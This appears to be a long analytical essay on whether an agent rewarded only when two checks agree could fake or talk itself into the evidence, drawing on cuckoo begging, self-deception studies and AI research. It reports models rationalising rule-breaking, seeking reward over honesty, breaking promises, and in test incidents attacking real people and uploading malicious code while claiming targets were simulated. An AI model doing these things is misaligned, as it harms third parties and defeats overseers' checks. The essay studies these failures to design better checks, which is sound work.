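Some attackers need to fool only one sensor because the other already shows what they want. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2022 attack that defeated eight perception systems, including some that combined camera and LiDAR, by giving the LiDAR alone false signals that were consistent with what the camera showed. In the household, a polite lodger who smiles at everyone would pass the cue check without any effort from the agent. The agent would then need only the 3 hours it takes to fool the concept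 check, and matching wouldn't help, because the smile and the supposed affection belong to the same person.

In other systems, one sensor matters much more than the other. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in five systems that combine a camera with radar. Moderate camera disturbances badly damaged both object detection and distance estimates, while radar disturbances did much less harm. The researchers attribute this mainly to the systems' heavy dependence on camera data. Because these systems blend their inputs, a bad camera image can spoil the result even when the radar is right. A strict agreement rule avoids that weakness, at least for false accepts, because neither check can override the other.

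Zhou and colleagues suggest checking whether the sensors are consistent with each other. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that a car can catch a false message from another vehicle by comparing it with its own sensors only if the attacker can't falsify those sensors too. The paper recommends either hardware that verifies that nobody has tampered with a sensor's output, or sensors that an attacker would have to fool in different ways.

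### The cuckoo's two signals

Evolution has also produced ways to fool a receiver that uses two kinds of signal. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds such as reed warblers. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick throws out the host's eggs or young. It then needs about as much food as a brood of four reed warblers, but the host parents see only one open mouth, or gape.

*Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls* (Davies, Kilner and Noble, 1998) first tested whether a chick's size alone was enough to get it fed like a cuckoo. The researchers replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, about as big as a young cuckoo. The parents brought it much less food than they would bring a cuckoo. When the researchers put a loudspeaker by the nest and played the calls of a cuckoo or of a whole reed warbler brood, the parents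 fed the lone chick at the same rate as a cuckoo.

The calls differ mostly in speed:

| Who is calling | Calls per second |
|---|---|
| One reed warbler chick | 0.3 |
| One blackbird or thrush chick | about 1 |
| A whole reed warbler brood | 3.6 |
| One cuckoo chick | 5.6 |

Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, explain why the cuckoo has to call faster than a whole brood. They measured how begging changes with the chicks' need for food, and how the parents' deliveries change with begging. Reed warblers use both the gapes and the calls, which together indicate hunger more accurately than either does alone. The cuckoo's visual display is too weak for the amount of food it needs, so it gets a full brood's share only by exaggerating its calls. Kilner thought the conclusions still held when Sridhar (2017) interviewed her for *Revisiting Kilner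 et al. 1999*.

This works because the parents in effect add the two signals. Suppose they gave one point for each gape and one for each chick's worth of calling. A brood of four would score 4 + 4 = 8, and a cuckoo with a single gape could match it by calling like seven chicks. If the parents went by the lower of the two scores, the cuckoo would get 1 point however fast it called. Under an agreement rule, too, a strong signal can't make up for a weak one, so the cuckoo's trick is evidence against adding up cues but not much evidence about requiring both.

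Other parasites have faked the harder signal. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, describe a chick that shows its foster parents a gape-coloured patch on its wing, so it seems to have more than one mouth. UCT's *Parasitic finches mimic their hosts to deceive foster parents* reports that the young of some African finches copy the appearance, sound and movements of their host's chicks, though University of Cambridge (2020) describes the evidence on movement as only qualitative. A host that required all three to match would still feed these chicks.

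Such tricks don't work on every host. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Nobel, Davies and colleagues (1999) reddened the mouths of nestlings of three host species, and the parents gave them no extra food. According to *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, didn't increase their feeding when researchers played them cuckoo calls, and the males fed their young less. A parasite therefore needs to exaggerate a signal that its particular host responds to. Parasites evolved such signals over many generations, but a planner that can predict its own checks could search much faster.

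The comparison with the household agent is also incomplete because gapes and calls are both simple cues. Nothing in these experiments resembles a concept check of whose chick it is. Some Australian hosts do reject cuckoo chicks, which Kilner called a complete shock, and researchers still don't fully understand why reed warblers don't.

### Knowing that the smile was paid for

Someone else reshaped the traffic cone that fooled the car, and the cuckoo fools the reed warbler without the warbler's help. The household agent has to fool itself, which is the main reason to expect its tricks to interfere with each other. It remembers the phone call, the fee and the rehearsal, so a concept check with access to those memories should reject "this person cares about me", however well the visitor smiles.

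Coaching a sign of affection also destroys its value as evidence for anyone who remembers the coaching, even if the sign would otherwise be convincing. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that a paid visitor cares about it, and one evening she stays an extra hour without pay. If a visitor who cares would do that half the time and one who doesn't would do it 5% of the time, the agent's confidence should rise to about 34%. But if the agent had asked her to stay late to look devoted, its confidence should remain at 5%, because both kinds of visitor would have stayed.

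Probability theory sets a limit on what such an agent can achieve. If it keeps its memories and updates its beliefs correctly, its confidence today equals the average confidence it expects to have later. Let *p* be its present confidence that a plan will lead to real care, and suppose the concept check accepts when confidence reaches *t*. The chance that the plan will pass is then at most

*p* / *t*.

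With *p* at 5% and *t* at 50%, the visitor passes at most 10% of the time. If the reward is worth 20 hours of effort and hiring her takes 3.5, the plan is worth at most 0.10 × 20 − 3.5 = −1.5. Real care is still worth 12, as calculated earlier, so the planner chooses it.

The limit disappears if the agent can forget. Suppose the visit passes 99% of the time once the agent has spent 2 hours making itself forget the fee. The fake is then worth 0.99 × 20 − 5.5 = 14.3, which is more than real care is worth. So interference protects the designer only if the agent can't easily mislead itself. Experiments on human self-deception have some bearing on whether it can.

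The limit also depends on the concept check rejecting paid company. But payment doesn't rule out affection, since many nurses and nannies grow fond of the people they look after. A sensible concept of care has to allow for that, and an agent could use this allowance to justify counting paid company as care.

### Shielding the concept from the agent

A designer might try to prevent self-persuasion by encapsulating the concept check, so that the agent's reasoning can't influence it. The cue check is already encapsulated, but the rubber spider shows that encapsulation blocks the influence of knowledge as well as wishes.

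The designer of a concept check faces the same dilemma. If the check can use everything the agent knows, it can take the fee into account, but the agent can influence the verdict by choosing what to recall and how to interpret it. If the designer shields the check from the agent's reasoning, the agent can't influence it that way, but the check may never receive the information that the visitor is an actor. The gosling that mistook a boot for its mother had a shielded concept of this kind.

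Suppose the shielded check uses only what happens in the room. The visitor's smile and her stories about old times satisfy both checks, and the fake takes 3.5 hours. If honesty takes 4 hours, the agent fakes. With an open check, the agent must also spend 2 hours persuading itself, for a total of 5.5, so it is honest. But if it learns to persuade itself ten times as fast, the total falls to 3.7 and it fakes again. An open check is therefore better against an agent that is slow to persuade itself, but a shielded check may be better against a fast one, provided that staging the evening remains difficult.

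A possible compromise between the two is to give the concept check information but shield it from the agent's persuasion. The check could read a complete record of the agent's calls, payments and plans, which the agent can't edit or select from, but not the agent's later opinions about what the record means. However long the agent thought about the visitor's kindness, the fee would still be in the record. The tamper-proof sensor hardware recommended for cars would provide part of this protection.

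But a secure record still needs interpreting. It can prove that the agent paid someone £40 on Tuesday, though not whether the money was for company or for the bus fare. Telling the difference requires a good deal of knowledge about people and money. If the designer freezes that knowledge, the agent may find a form of payment that the check doesn't detect. If the check keeps learning from the agent's own picture of the world, it can absorb the agent's excuses too. A shielded check with a good record would probably make staging harder, but someone other than the agent would need to update it.

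### Leaving the staging to someone else

The agent could also avoid learning about the staging by asking an agency to send friendly company without saying who is being paid. The record then contains no fee for any particular visitor and no coaching. The agency also does most of the work, so if writing the request and earning the money takes 1 hour, this is the easiest plan so far.

Whether the scheme succeeds depends on how the concept check works. If the check accepts any friendly visitor unless it finds proof of staging, the agent can pass simply by not knowing which visitors are actors. If the check estimates how likely the visitor is to care, that ignorance doesn't help. An agent that expects 95% of the agency's visitors to be actors should still be only 5% confident that a charming one cares. The request for secrecy is also evidence of staging, since someone looking for real friends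 has little reason to make it. A designer should therefore require positive evidence that a visitor cares, even though this will exclude some shy or undemonstrative people.

A vaguer form of delegation is harder to catch. Suppose the agent subscribes to a household support service for the cleaning, and the service also pays people to drop in and be pleasant. The agent notices that both checks accept more often in the months when it subscribes, so it keeps subscribing without ever considering why. The planner only needs to predict the verdicts, which it can do without any belief about actors. Because the agent doesn't know that the plan involves staging, an open check has no knowledge of it to use, and judging the plan in advance wouldn't help either. A record of the agent's plans would show only that it wanted the floors clean and the evenings to go well.

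To catch this, the concept check would need information the agent doesn't have, such as the service's own accounts. The designer could obtain these for a few evenings, or she could make the check reject any affection that begins soon after the agent starts paying for something. The second rule would catch the support service, but it would also reject a friend the agent met at a dance class.

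## Can an agent talk itself into the concept?

An agent that staged a visit has to overlook the staging before it can judge that the visitor cares. How hard this is depends on how much its wants can influence its beliefs.

### Why people see lions

The blogger Scott Alexander poses a puzzle about this in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. If lions maul you in Lion Country, you should become less likely to go there again. Learning from reward has this effect because a plan that turns out worse than expected loses influence. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, so if the visual system learned from reward in the same way, it would learn not to recognise lions, and a lion would eat you. Alexander concludes that the parts of the brain that perceive must learn differently from the parts that choose actions.

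Some readers objected that reward alone could solve the problem, since a lion's bite is far worse than a fright. In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander replies with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. He feels rich when the arrow is green and poor when it is red. Nothing punishes him for misreading the arrow, yet he doesn't start seeing red arrows as green. Alexander grants that this may instead be because learning to misread one arrow might damage the rest of his vision.

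The household designer should train her concept check on a task where its own verdicts can't raise its score, such as predicting what people will do next. If the agent's reward also trained the check, each acceptance would make the next one more likely, and the agent might come to see devotion in anyone who smiled.

Even then, the separation isn't complete, because finding things out takes action. Alexander imagines a yellowish blob at the edge of your vision. Most people would turn to look, but many who suspect they are behind on their taxes avoid opening the program that would show whether they are. One commenter thinks vision has a safeguard that opening a letter from the tax office lacks, because the brain region that directs visual attention gets its own reward for noticing anything scary or exciting.

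### Two loopholes

Byrnes gives a more detailed account in *Valence & Beliefs*. He thinks the brain's model of the world learns by predicting what the senses will deliver next and correcting its errors. Someone who hopes to find their wallet full of cash and finds it empty therefore learns that it is empty. But people's wants affect what they do, and what they do affects what the model learns from. Byrnes identifies two loopholes:

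- Control of movement determines what a person looks at, what they read and whom they talk to.
- Control of attention determines what they think about and for how long.

His example is someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent. They can't simply decide to believe it, but they can come to believe it sincerely by searching for news about violent socialists, reading the first 50 stories and avoiding thinking about what they are doing.

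The household agent could use both loopholes. It can use its control over its movements to hire a visitor, which satisfies the cue check, and to leave the agency's invoice unopened, which helps with the concept check. It can also use its control over its attention to dwell on the visitor's kindness, which affects only the concept check.

An agent also finds it easier to search for reasons when it wants the conclusion. Byrnes compares this to working out how to open a coconut, where the pleasant thought of the open coconut stays in mind and keeps you searching. Looking for flaws in your own design is harder because the thought of failure is unpleasant, so you tend to stop early. The household agent would likewise find it easier to think of reasons why the visitor might care than why she might not.

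An agent's desires can even shape the concept. Byrnes thinks the brain groups things partly by how good or bad they feel. Someone who likes religion and dislikes Scientology will tend to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. An agent that enjoys paid visits might come to count them as care. It could do so without forgetting the fee or believing anything false about the visitor, so no failed prediction would expose the change.

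*Why Motivated Reasoning?* describes a mental conflict like the one between the household planner and its concept check. At 10 pm, someone's long-range planner tells them to stop playing a computer game and go to bed. Their short-range planner wants to keep playing, so it tries out thoughts until one satisfies the long-range planner, such as "this isn't a natural stopping point". The post treats this as a recent flaw in human evolution. Byrnes replies that it needs no special explanation, because any mind that searches for thoughts that seem good will discover that it can avoid unpleasant ones.

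A commenter points out that gamblers overrate their lottery tickets even though they seem to gain nothing from it in the short term, unless the belief itself is pleasant. The household agent does gain from such a belief, because it gets no reward unless the concept check passes. In this respect, the agreement rule gives the agent a stronger motive for self-deception than many people have.

### How many reasons it takes

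Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people reach a conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for supporting facts and combine them into new beliefs. Someone who wants to succeed at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may invent a theory about why their personality suits academic work. People feel objective because they don't notice that the search was biased, or that a different wish would have led them to other memories. When the opposing arguments are strong, they often have to accept a conclusion they dislike.

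We can estimate how many memories the household agent would need to make such a case. Suppose again that it is 5% confident that a visitor cares about it, and that the concept check accepts at 50%. It has many memories of her, half of them twice as likely if she cares and half twice as likely if she doesn't. If it recalled them evenly, its confidence would stay at 5%. If it recalls only favourable ones and treats them as independent evidence, four raise its confidence to 46% and five raise it to 63%, which passes the check.

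Suppose the agent reads a message in which the visitor complains about having to come, and suppose such a message is 100 times as likely if she doesn't care as if she does. The agent then needs 11 favourable memories instead of five. With only eight, its confidence reaches 12%. It could avoid needing the extra memories by never reading the message, so control of movement can make rationalisation easier.

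Kunda also reviews experiments in which people had a reason to be accurate. Those who expected to justify their judgements to others often reasoned more carefully and showed less bias. In Philip Tetlock's studies, this expectation reduced bias only if people had it before they saw the evidence. A designer who wants her agent to defend its verdicts should therefore tell it so before the visit. But a wish to be accurate doesn't always help, and in one experiment it made people give more weight to irrelevant information.

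*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews what psychologists still disagree about, including whether any wish can bias reasoning or only wishes tied to a person's identity. Someone may doubt bad news about coffee because they enjoy drinking it, or because they see themselves as a coffee drinker. If identity were necessary, an artificial agent without one might be safer. But some experiments have found similar biases in simple, abstract learning tasks unrelated to identity, although nobody knows whether the mechanism is the same.

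It is also hard to tell whether a wish caused a bias. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s explained the early results without appealing to motivation. A person who already has good reason to think well of themselves may reasonably doubt evidence that they failed. The same difficulty arises with language models.

### Hearts in ice water

In the best-known experiment in which people seem to have faked a sign and then believed it, Quattrone and Tversky (1984, *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear. The students then exercised and repeated the test. Before the second test, some heard that people with a healthier type of heart can tolerate the cold longer after exercise, and the others heard the opposite.

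Staying in the water longer can't change someone's heart type. It is at most a sign of that type, and it stops being a sign if they do it on purpose. Yet most of the students changed their tolerance in the direction that supposedly indicated a healthy heart, and most denied consciously trying to, according to the Stanford University News Service. Exploring Your Mind, a popular psychology website, reports that 29 of the 38 students denied that the information had influenced them, and that 60% of those 29 then said they had a healthy heart.

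So about 17 people may have both produced the sign and believed it. The other 12 or so denied any influence but didn't conclude that their hearts were healthy, so producing the sign didn't guarantee the belief. The household agent would also have to both produce the sign and believe it when dealing with its visitor.

The students may have wanted to impress the experimenters rather than reassure themselves. Wanting to look tough wouldn't explain why one group took their arms out sooner, but wanting to look healthy could explain what both groups did. The experiment was also small, and some of the students who denied making an effort may have been right.

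*Self-deception requires vagueness*, by Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and York Hagmayer (2010), tested a similar effect with a different task. Participants tracked dots on a screen as quickly as they could. Some had learned that speed indicated above-average intelligence, and others that it indicated below-average intelligence. They shifted their speed in the flattering direction when feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave exact figures. Exact figures presumably make it harder to overlook that you are slowing down on purpose.

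Danica Mijović-Prelec and Drazen Prelec (2010) formally model how one mind can play both parts. An acting part chooses actions, including what the person says. A judging part observes those actions, draws conclusions from them and produces the matching feelings. The acting part can therefore choose actions that lead the judging part to a pleasant conclusion. This is close to the household planner and its concept check, except that the planner can also act on other people. In an accompanying experiment, participants sorted unfamiliar symbols into categories for money, and the amount of self-deception varied with the payments. The model also allows the judging part to partly discount the evidence. A concept check could likewise discount any sign that the agent had a motive to produce.

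### Language models that reason towards an answer

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can watch for the same pattern. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. A hint might be an expert's opinion, a tag marking one option as correct, or an answer the model had supposedly already given. The researchers looked for cases where a model switched to the hinted answer.

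Hints changed the models' answers least often on algebra problems and much more often on common-sense questions. You can check a step in algebra, but many answers to a common-sense question can sound right. This fits the idea that vague concepts are easier to distort. However, an expert's opinion is also evidence, and it makes sense to rely on it more when you can't work out the answer yourself. The most effective hint was a request to explain an answer the model had supposedly already given.

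A probe of a model's internal activity, applied before the model had written any reasoning, predicted whether the hint would change its answer. The probe did about as well as a small language model that read all the reasoning afterwards. The designer of a household agent could in principle use such a probe to catch the agent before it started justifying its choice.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, gave a model something closer to a desire. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with rewards for one kind of choice, such as taking a smaller payoff now over a larger one later or, in another version, complying with harmful requests. Then they gave the trained model written principles that required the opposite.

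As training progressed, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly argued that it was following them. In one case, it was supposed to choose the greatest long-term benefit but took the immediate payoff, partly because "I may not even need it in a year". In another, it decided that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to oppose racism. A larger model rated how biased the reasoning was. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of the larger model's on a five-point scale.

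The team then asked an untrained copy of the small model to judge whether each answer followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, the copy spotted a violation when given only the answer, but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. A stronger model made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases. This is a reason to give the household agent's concept check the record of a visit without the agent's arguments about it, particularly if the check is no more capable than the agent.

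Howe and Carroll distinguish rationalising from lying about one's reasoning. A model can accurately report biased thoughts, so making an agent report honestly won't necessarily stop it from rationalising. They used one small model and ran each experiment only once. Most of the prompts also asked the model for its preferred answer before it considered the principles, which may have encouraged it to justify that answer. The model complied more when given stricter instructions, but its compliance still usually declined with training.

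### Bent or never consulted?

Later incidents with much stronger models raise a harder question. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the most severe case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but no harm resulted.

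*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated versions of the incident. The researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether an attack would be harmful (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). The model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. Changing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test didn't reduce the attacks. The model often justified them by claiming, for invalid reasons, that the people were simulated.

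There are two ways to interpret this gap between judgement and conduct. The model may have applied the concept "this would harm a real person" to a distorted picture of the situation. Or it may never have consulted the concept while it worked, and only applied it when somebody asked. Under the agreement rule, an agent earns rewards only when its concept check accepts, so it can't skip the check. Only the first possibility would therefore threaten the rule directly.

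The best evidence of bending comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of other incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was solving a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access. It did have access, and it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, from which 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic later took each piece of output that Mythos 5 had received and showed it to separate copies of the model without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the task, Mythos 5 had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

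Some of this gap may be reasonable, because the copies lacked the statement that there was no internet access. But even an agent that starts out 99% sure of a simulation should change its mind after seven independent pieces of evidence that are each twice as likely on the real internet. The model saw many more than seven outputs, though they weren't all independent. The direction of its mistakes also suggests bias. According to The Indian Express, it never wrongly argued in AISI's tests that simulated targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes one run in which the model conceded that GitHub was "genuinely real" but still treated the developers on it, whose reality was harder to check, as part of the exercise.

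Other results suggest that the concept had little influence on what the model did. Anthropic reran the PyPI incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test about 45% of the time. It also seemed to continue partly because it had already started. It stopped at once in 90% of runs when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it read, but stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

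However, a plain statement that the host was on the public internet ended the original plan every time, so the concept had some control once the evidence was unambiguous. AISI's edited summaries didn't have this effect, perhaps because a summary is further back in the model's context than the latest output. But the two tests also differed in other ways.

A second Anthropic model, used only for internal research, shows more clearly how an agent can keep a rule while distorting the facts it depends on. When asked whether it would continue if its targets were certainly real, it answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those cases it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do. When the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that the targets were real, it never attacked them, but it always began looking for other targets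 that might be simulated. This resembles displacement, except that the agent moves to a new belief or a new target instead of a new trick.

Anthropic also checked the models' internal activity for hidden doubts. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, one tool found signs that the model represented the internet as real. The tool's output can be made up, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. They don't establish whether the model knew it was misleading itself.

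Both explanations are probably partly right. The model distorted its view of the situation when the evidence was ambiguous, and it sometimes carried on even after acknowledging that the target might be real. The size of the problem also varies between models. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in reruns from one point in the AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

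An agent has less motive to fool its senses or concepts if it can honestly give up on a task. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time, within four turns of finding that its original target was gone. A household agent that could report that affection was impossible on a given evening, as Millidge suggests, would have less reason to convince itself that a paid visitor was a friend.

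### Cheap and costly concepts

Byrnes points out that few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because a mistake soon gets them wet. They deceive themselves much more about politics, where a wrong belief seldom costs them anything directly. Together with the experiments on vagueness, this suggests how hard different versions of the household agent's concept would be to bend:

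| What the concept check asks | How hard it is to bend | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is somebody in the room? | Very hard | A wrong answer soon leads to failed predictions |
| Did I pay her to come? | Hard if the agent sees the record | The answer is exact, but the agent can avoid looking |
| Would she come without pay? | Moderately easy | A test would settle it, but the agent can put it off |
| Does she care about me? | Easy | Many kinds of behaviour could count, and feedback is slow |

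The designer can make the last question harder for the agent to reinterpret by tying it to the others. For example, she could require that the visitor has come at least three times without pay. The agent can't rationalise away an exact count, although it can still stage the visits by paying the visitor in some other way. The stricter rule also rejects a devoted nurse who only comes when on duty.

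She could also stop the agent from ignoring unwelcome facts. Byrnes thinks anxiety and itches do this for people by holding their attention on a problem whether they like it or not. The household agent could have a similar mechanism that brings the fee to mind whenever it judges a visitor. This would partly close the attention loophole, but the agent could still decide that the fee didn't matter.

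The movement loophole needs a different remedy. The best way to find out whether the visitor cares is to stop paying her for a month, but an agent that benefits from believing she cares has a reason to postpone the test. So the designer, rather than the agent, should decide when the payments stop.

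## Do trained agents aim at their checks?

The household planner wants its checks to accept because its designer built it that way. Most current AI agents get their aims from training instead, and nobody writes those aims down. If the designer rewards an agent whenever an evening passes both checks, the agent may come to want affection, like value-child, or to want the checks to accept, which is Turner's grader-optimization. Or it may only pick up habits, such as cooking supper and asking about the housemate's day. Agents of all three kinds can earn the same rewards for a long time, but only an agent that wants acceptance has a reason to look for a new fake whenever a check blocks the old one.

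### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this aim in a real training run. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The model needn't want approval for its own sake. It would also count if it pleased its grader only to stop anyone from modifying it.

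When the grader and the developer want the same thing, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that serves the developer. The team therefore changed what the models believed:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards one harmless coding style, such as double quotation marks, and users prefer the opposite.
2. A language model expanded each party's side of the story into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents covered only what each party wanted, so the model had no AI behaviour to imitate.
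3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
4. Both copies wrote code, and the researchers counted how often each used double quotation marks.

If the first copy used them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would show a gap in the other direction. The paper mostly reports gaps in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a rate already close to 0 or 100% has little room to move.

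Early trials with only one party's preference failed because the models assumed that other parties shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must endorse the law. The household designer could avoid this in the same way, by teaching one copy of her agent that the checks favour evenings at home while she prefers evenings out, and teaching another copy the reverse.

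### One training run of o3

The team applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3, all from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law that served as a control. For each checkpoint, they retrained 36 copies, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairings of these parties and two directions, and ran the copies on 14 coding tests.

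The model sided with the grader more at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later model hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a test about keeping promises, but results were mixed on two of the other main tests.

The promise test also served as an experiment on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it couldn't complete without the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed the two. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

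| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds that the model broke a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

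The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't cause the lying. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A designer with accurate checks could get good behaviour from a model like this. But if both her checks accept paid visitors, telling the agent that she disapproves may make little difference.

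### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also tested two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for one of these models, compared with 33 for its original version, and 15 for the other, compared with 2 for its original version.

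The evidence about o3 comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training a model on false documents may also change more than the intended belief. The researchers needed many attempts to find a recipe that worked, and they warn that finding no gap on a new model would be hard to interpret.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this type of training, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may have failed to reveal it. Reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it's not clear that it usually does.

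The method also measures whether a model follows its instructions or its grader when the two conflict, which is different from how hard it searches for exploits. In one test, a late o3 checkpoint had to give a random odd number. A stray block of data described a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4. The model didn't have to discover anything, whereas the household planner needs more initiative because it has to find a situation that fools both of its checks.

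### Why varied training might favour it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

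Related work borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, a trait's average level changes in each generation by

Cov(trait, reward) / average reward.

Suppose that on 10% of evenings the household agent thinks about what its checks will accept. It earns an average of 0.8 on those evenings and 0.5 on the others, so the overall average is 0.53 and the covariance is 0.027. If training worked like natural selection, one round would raise the share of such evenings from 10% to about 15%.

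Thinking about the checks could become more common during training even if it has no effect on reward, just because careful agents do it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a trait that doesn't affect reward but tends to accompany good actions, and finds that it can spread along with them. A trait that never appears can't spread, so a designer would ideally start with an agent that never thinks about its checks. That may be hard with current models. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that found signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up.

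Variety matters because it divides up the practice. *Physics of RL* describes an earlier toy model in which reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it starts out rare, as long as the training is varied enough. Reward-seeking needs more variety to dominate when it starts out rarer.

A crude calculation shows the effect. Suppose the agent trains on 2,000 evenings, split equally among kinds of household. Each evening adds 0.01 to the logit of a habit that suits only that kind of household, and 0.005 to the logit of a general strategy, "find out what earns reward". The habits start at 0 and the general strategy starts at −7, so it is initially about 1,100 times less likely than each habit.

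| Kinds of household | Final logit of each habit | Final logit of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 3 |

With ten kinds of household, no narrow habit gets enough practice to keep its lead, so variety favors general strategies. Aiming at the check is one, but so is wanting real affection, which gets practice in every household where affection is possible. Which of the two the agent learns depends on the evenings when they earn different rewards.

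### The same two checks in every household

Redwood Research's behavioral selection model describes this contest in general terms. In the model, training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the behaviour it produces gets the pattern selected, and the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was to begin with.

Suppose seeking affection and seeking acceptance by the checks both earn a reward on 95% of training evenings. On the other 5%, the checks accept a fake or reject real care, so only seeking acceptance earns one. Under simple selection, each round multiplies the odds of seeking acceptance by 1/0.95. If its share starts at one in 1,000, it reaches about 14% after 100 rounds and 97% after 200.

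A second check can slow this down. If it cut the evenings on which the two aims earn different rewards from 5% to 1%, 100 rounds would multiply the odds by less than 3 instead of about 170. Unlike a directed planner, training is affected by how often the checks are wrong, so even a check that such a planner could fool might keep an agent from becoming one. A cue check that often rejects tired but real affection would speed it up, because it adds evenings on which only seeking acceptance is rewarded.

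One drawback of using the same two checks in every household is that a visitor's script that passes in one will pass in the others, so it is practiced in all of them. The agent might never need to think about its checks. It could learn to value any smiling person with a plausible story, because nearly every accepted evening includes one. Højmark and colleagues wouldn't call this agent reward-seeking, since it doesn't represent a grader, but it would still hire the visitor.

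The designer could use a different smile detector and a differently trained concept in each household, so that a trick that fooled one pair of checks would often fail elsewhere. But an agent that worked out what the local checks accept would still succeed in every household. The usual remedy for a wrong aim is to add training situations where it and the intended aim lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts how the grader will score it does well in the new situations too.

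### Cheating rates across models

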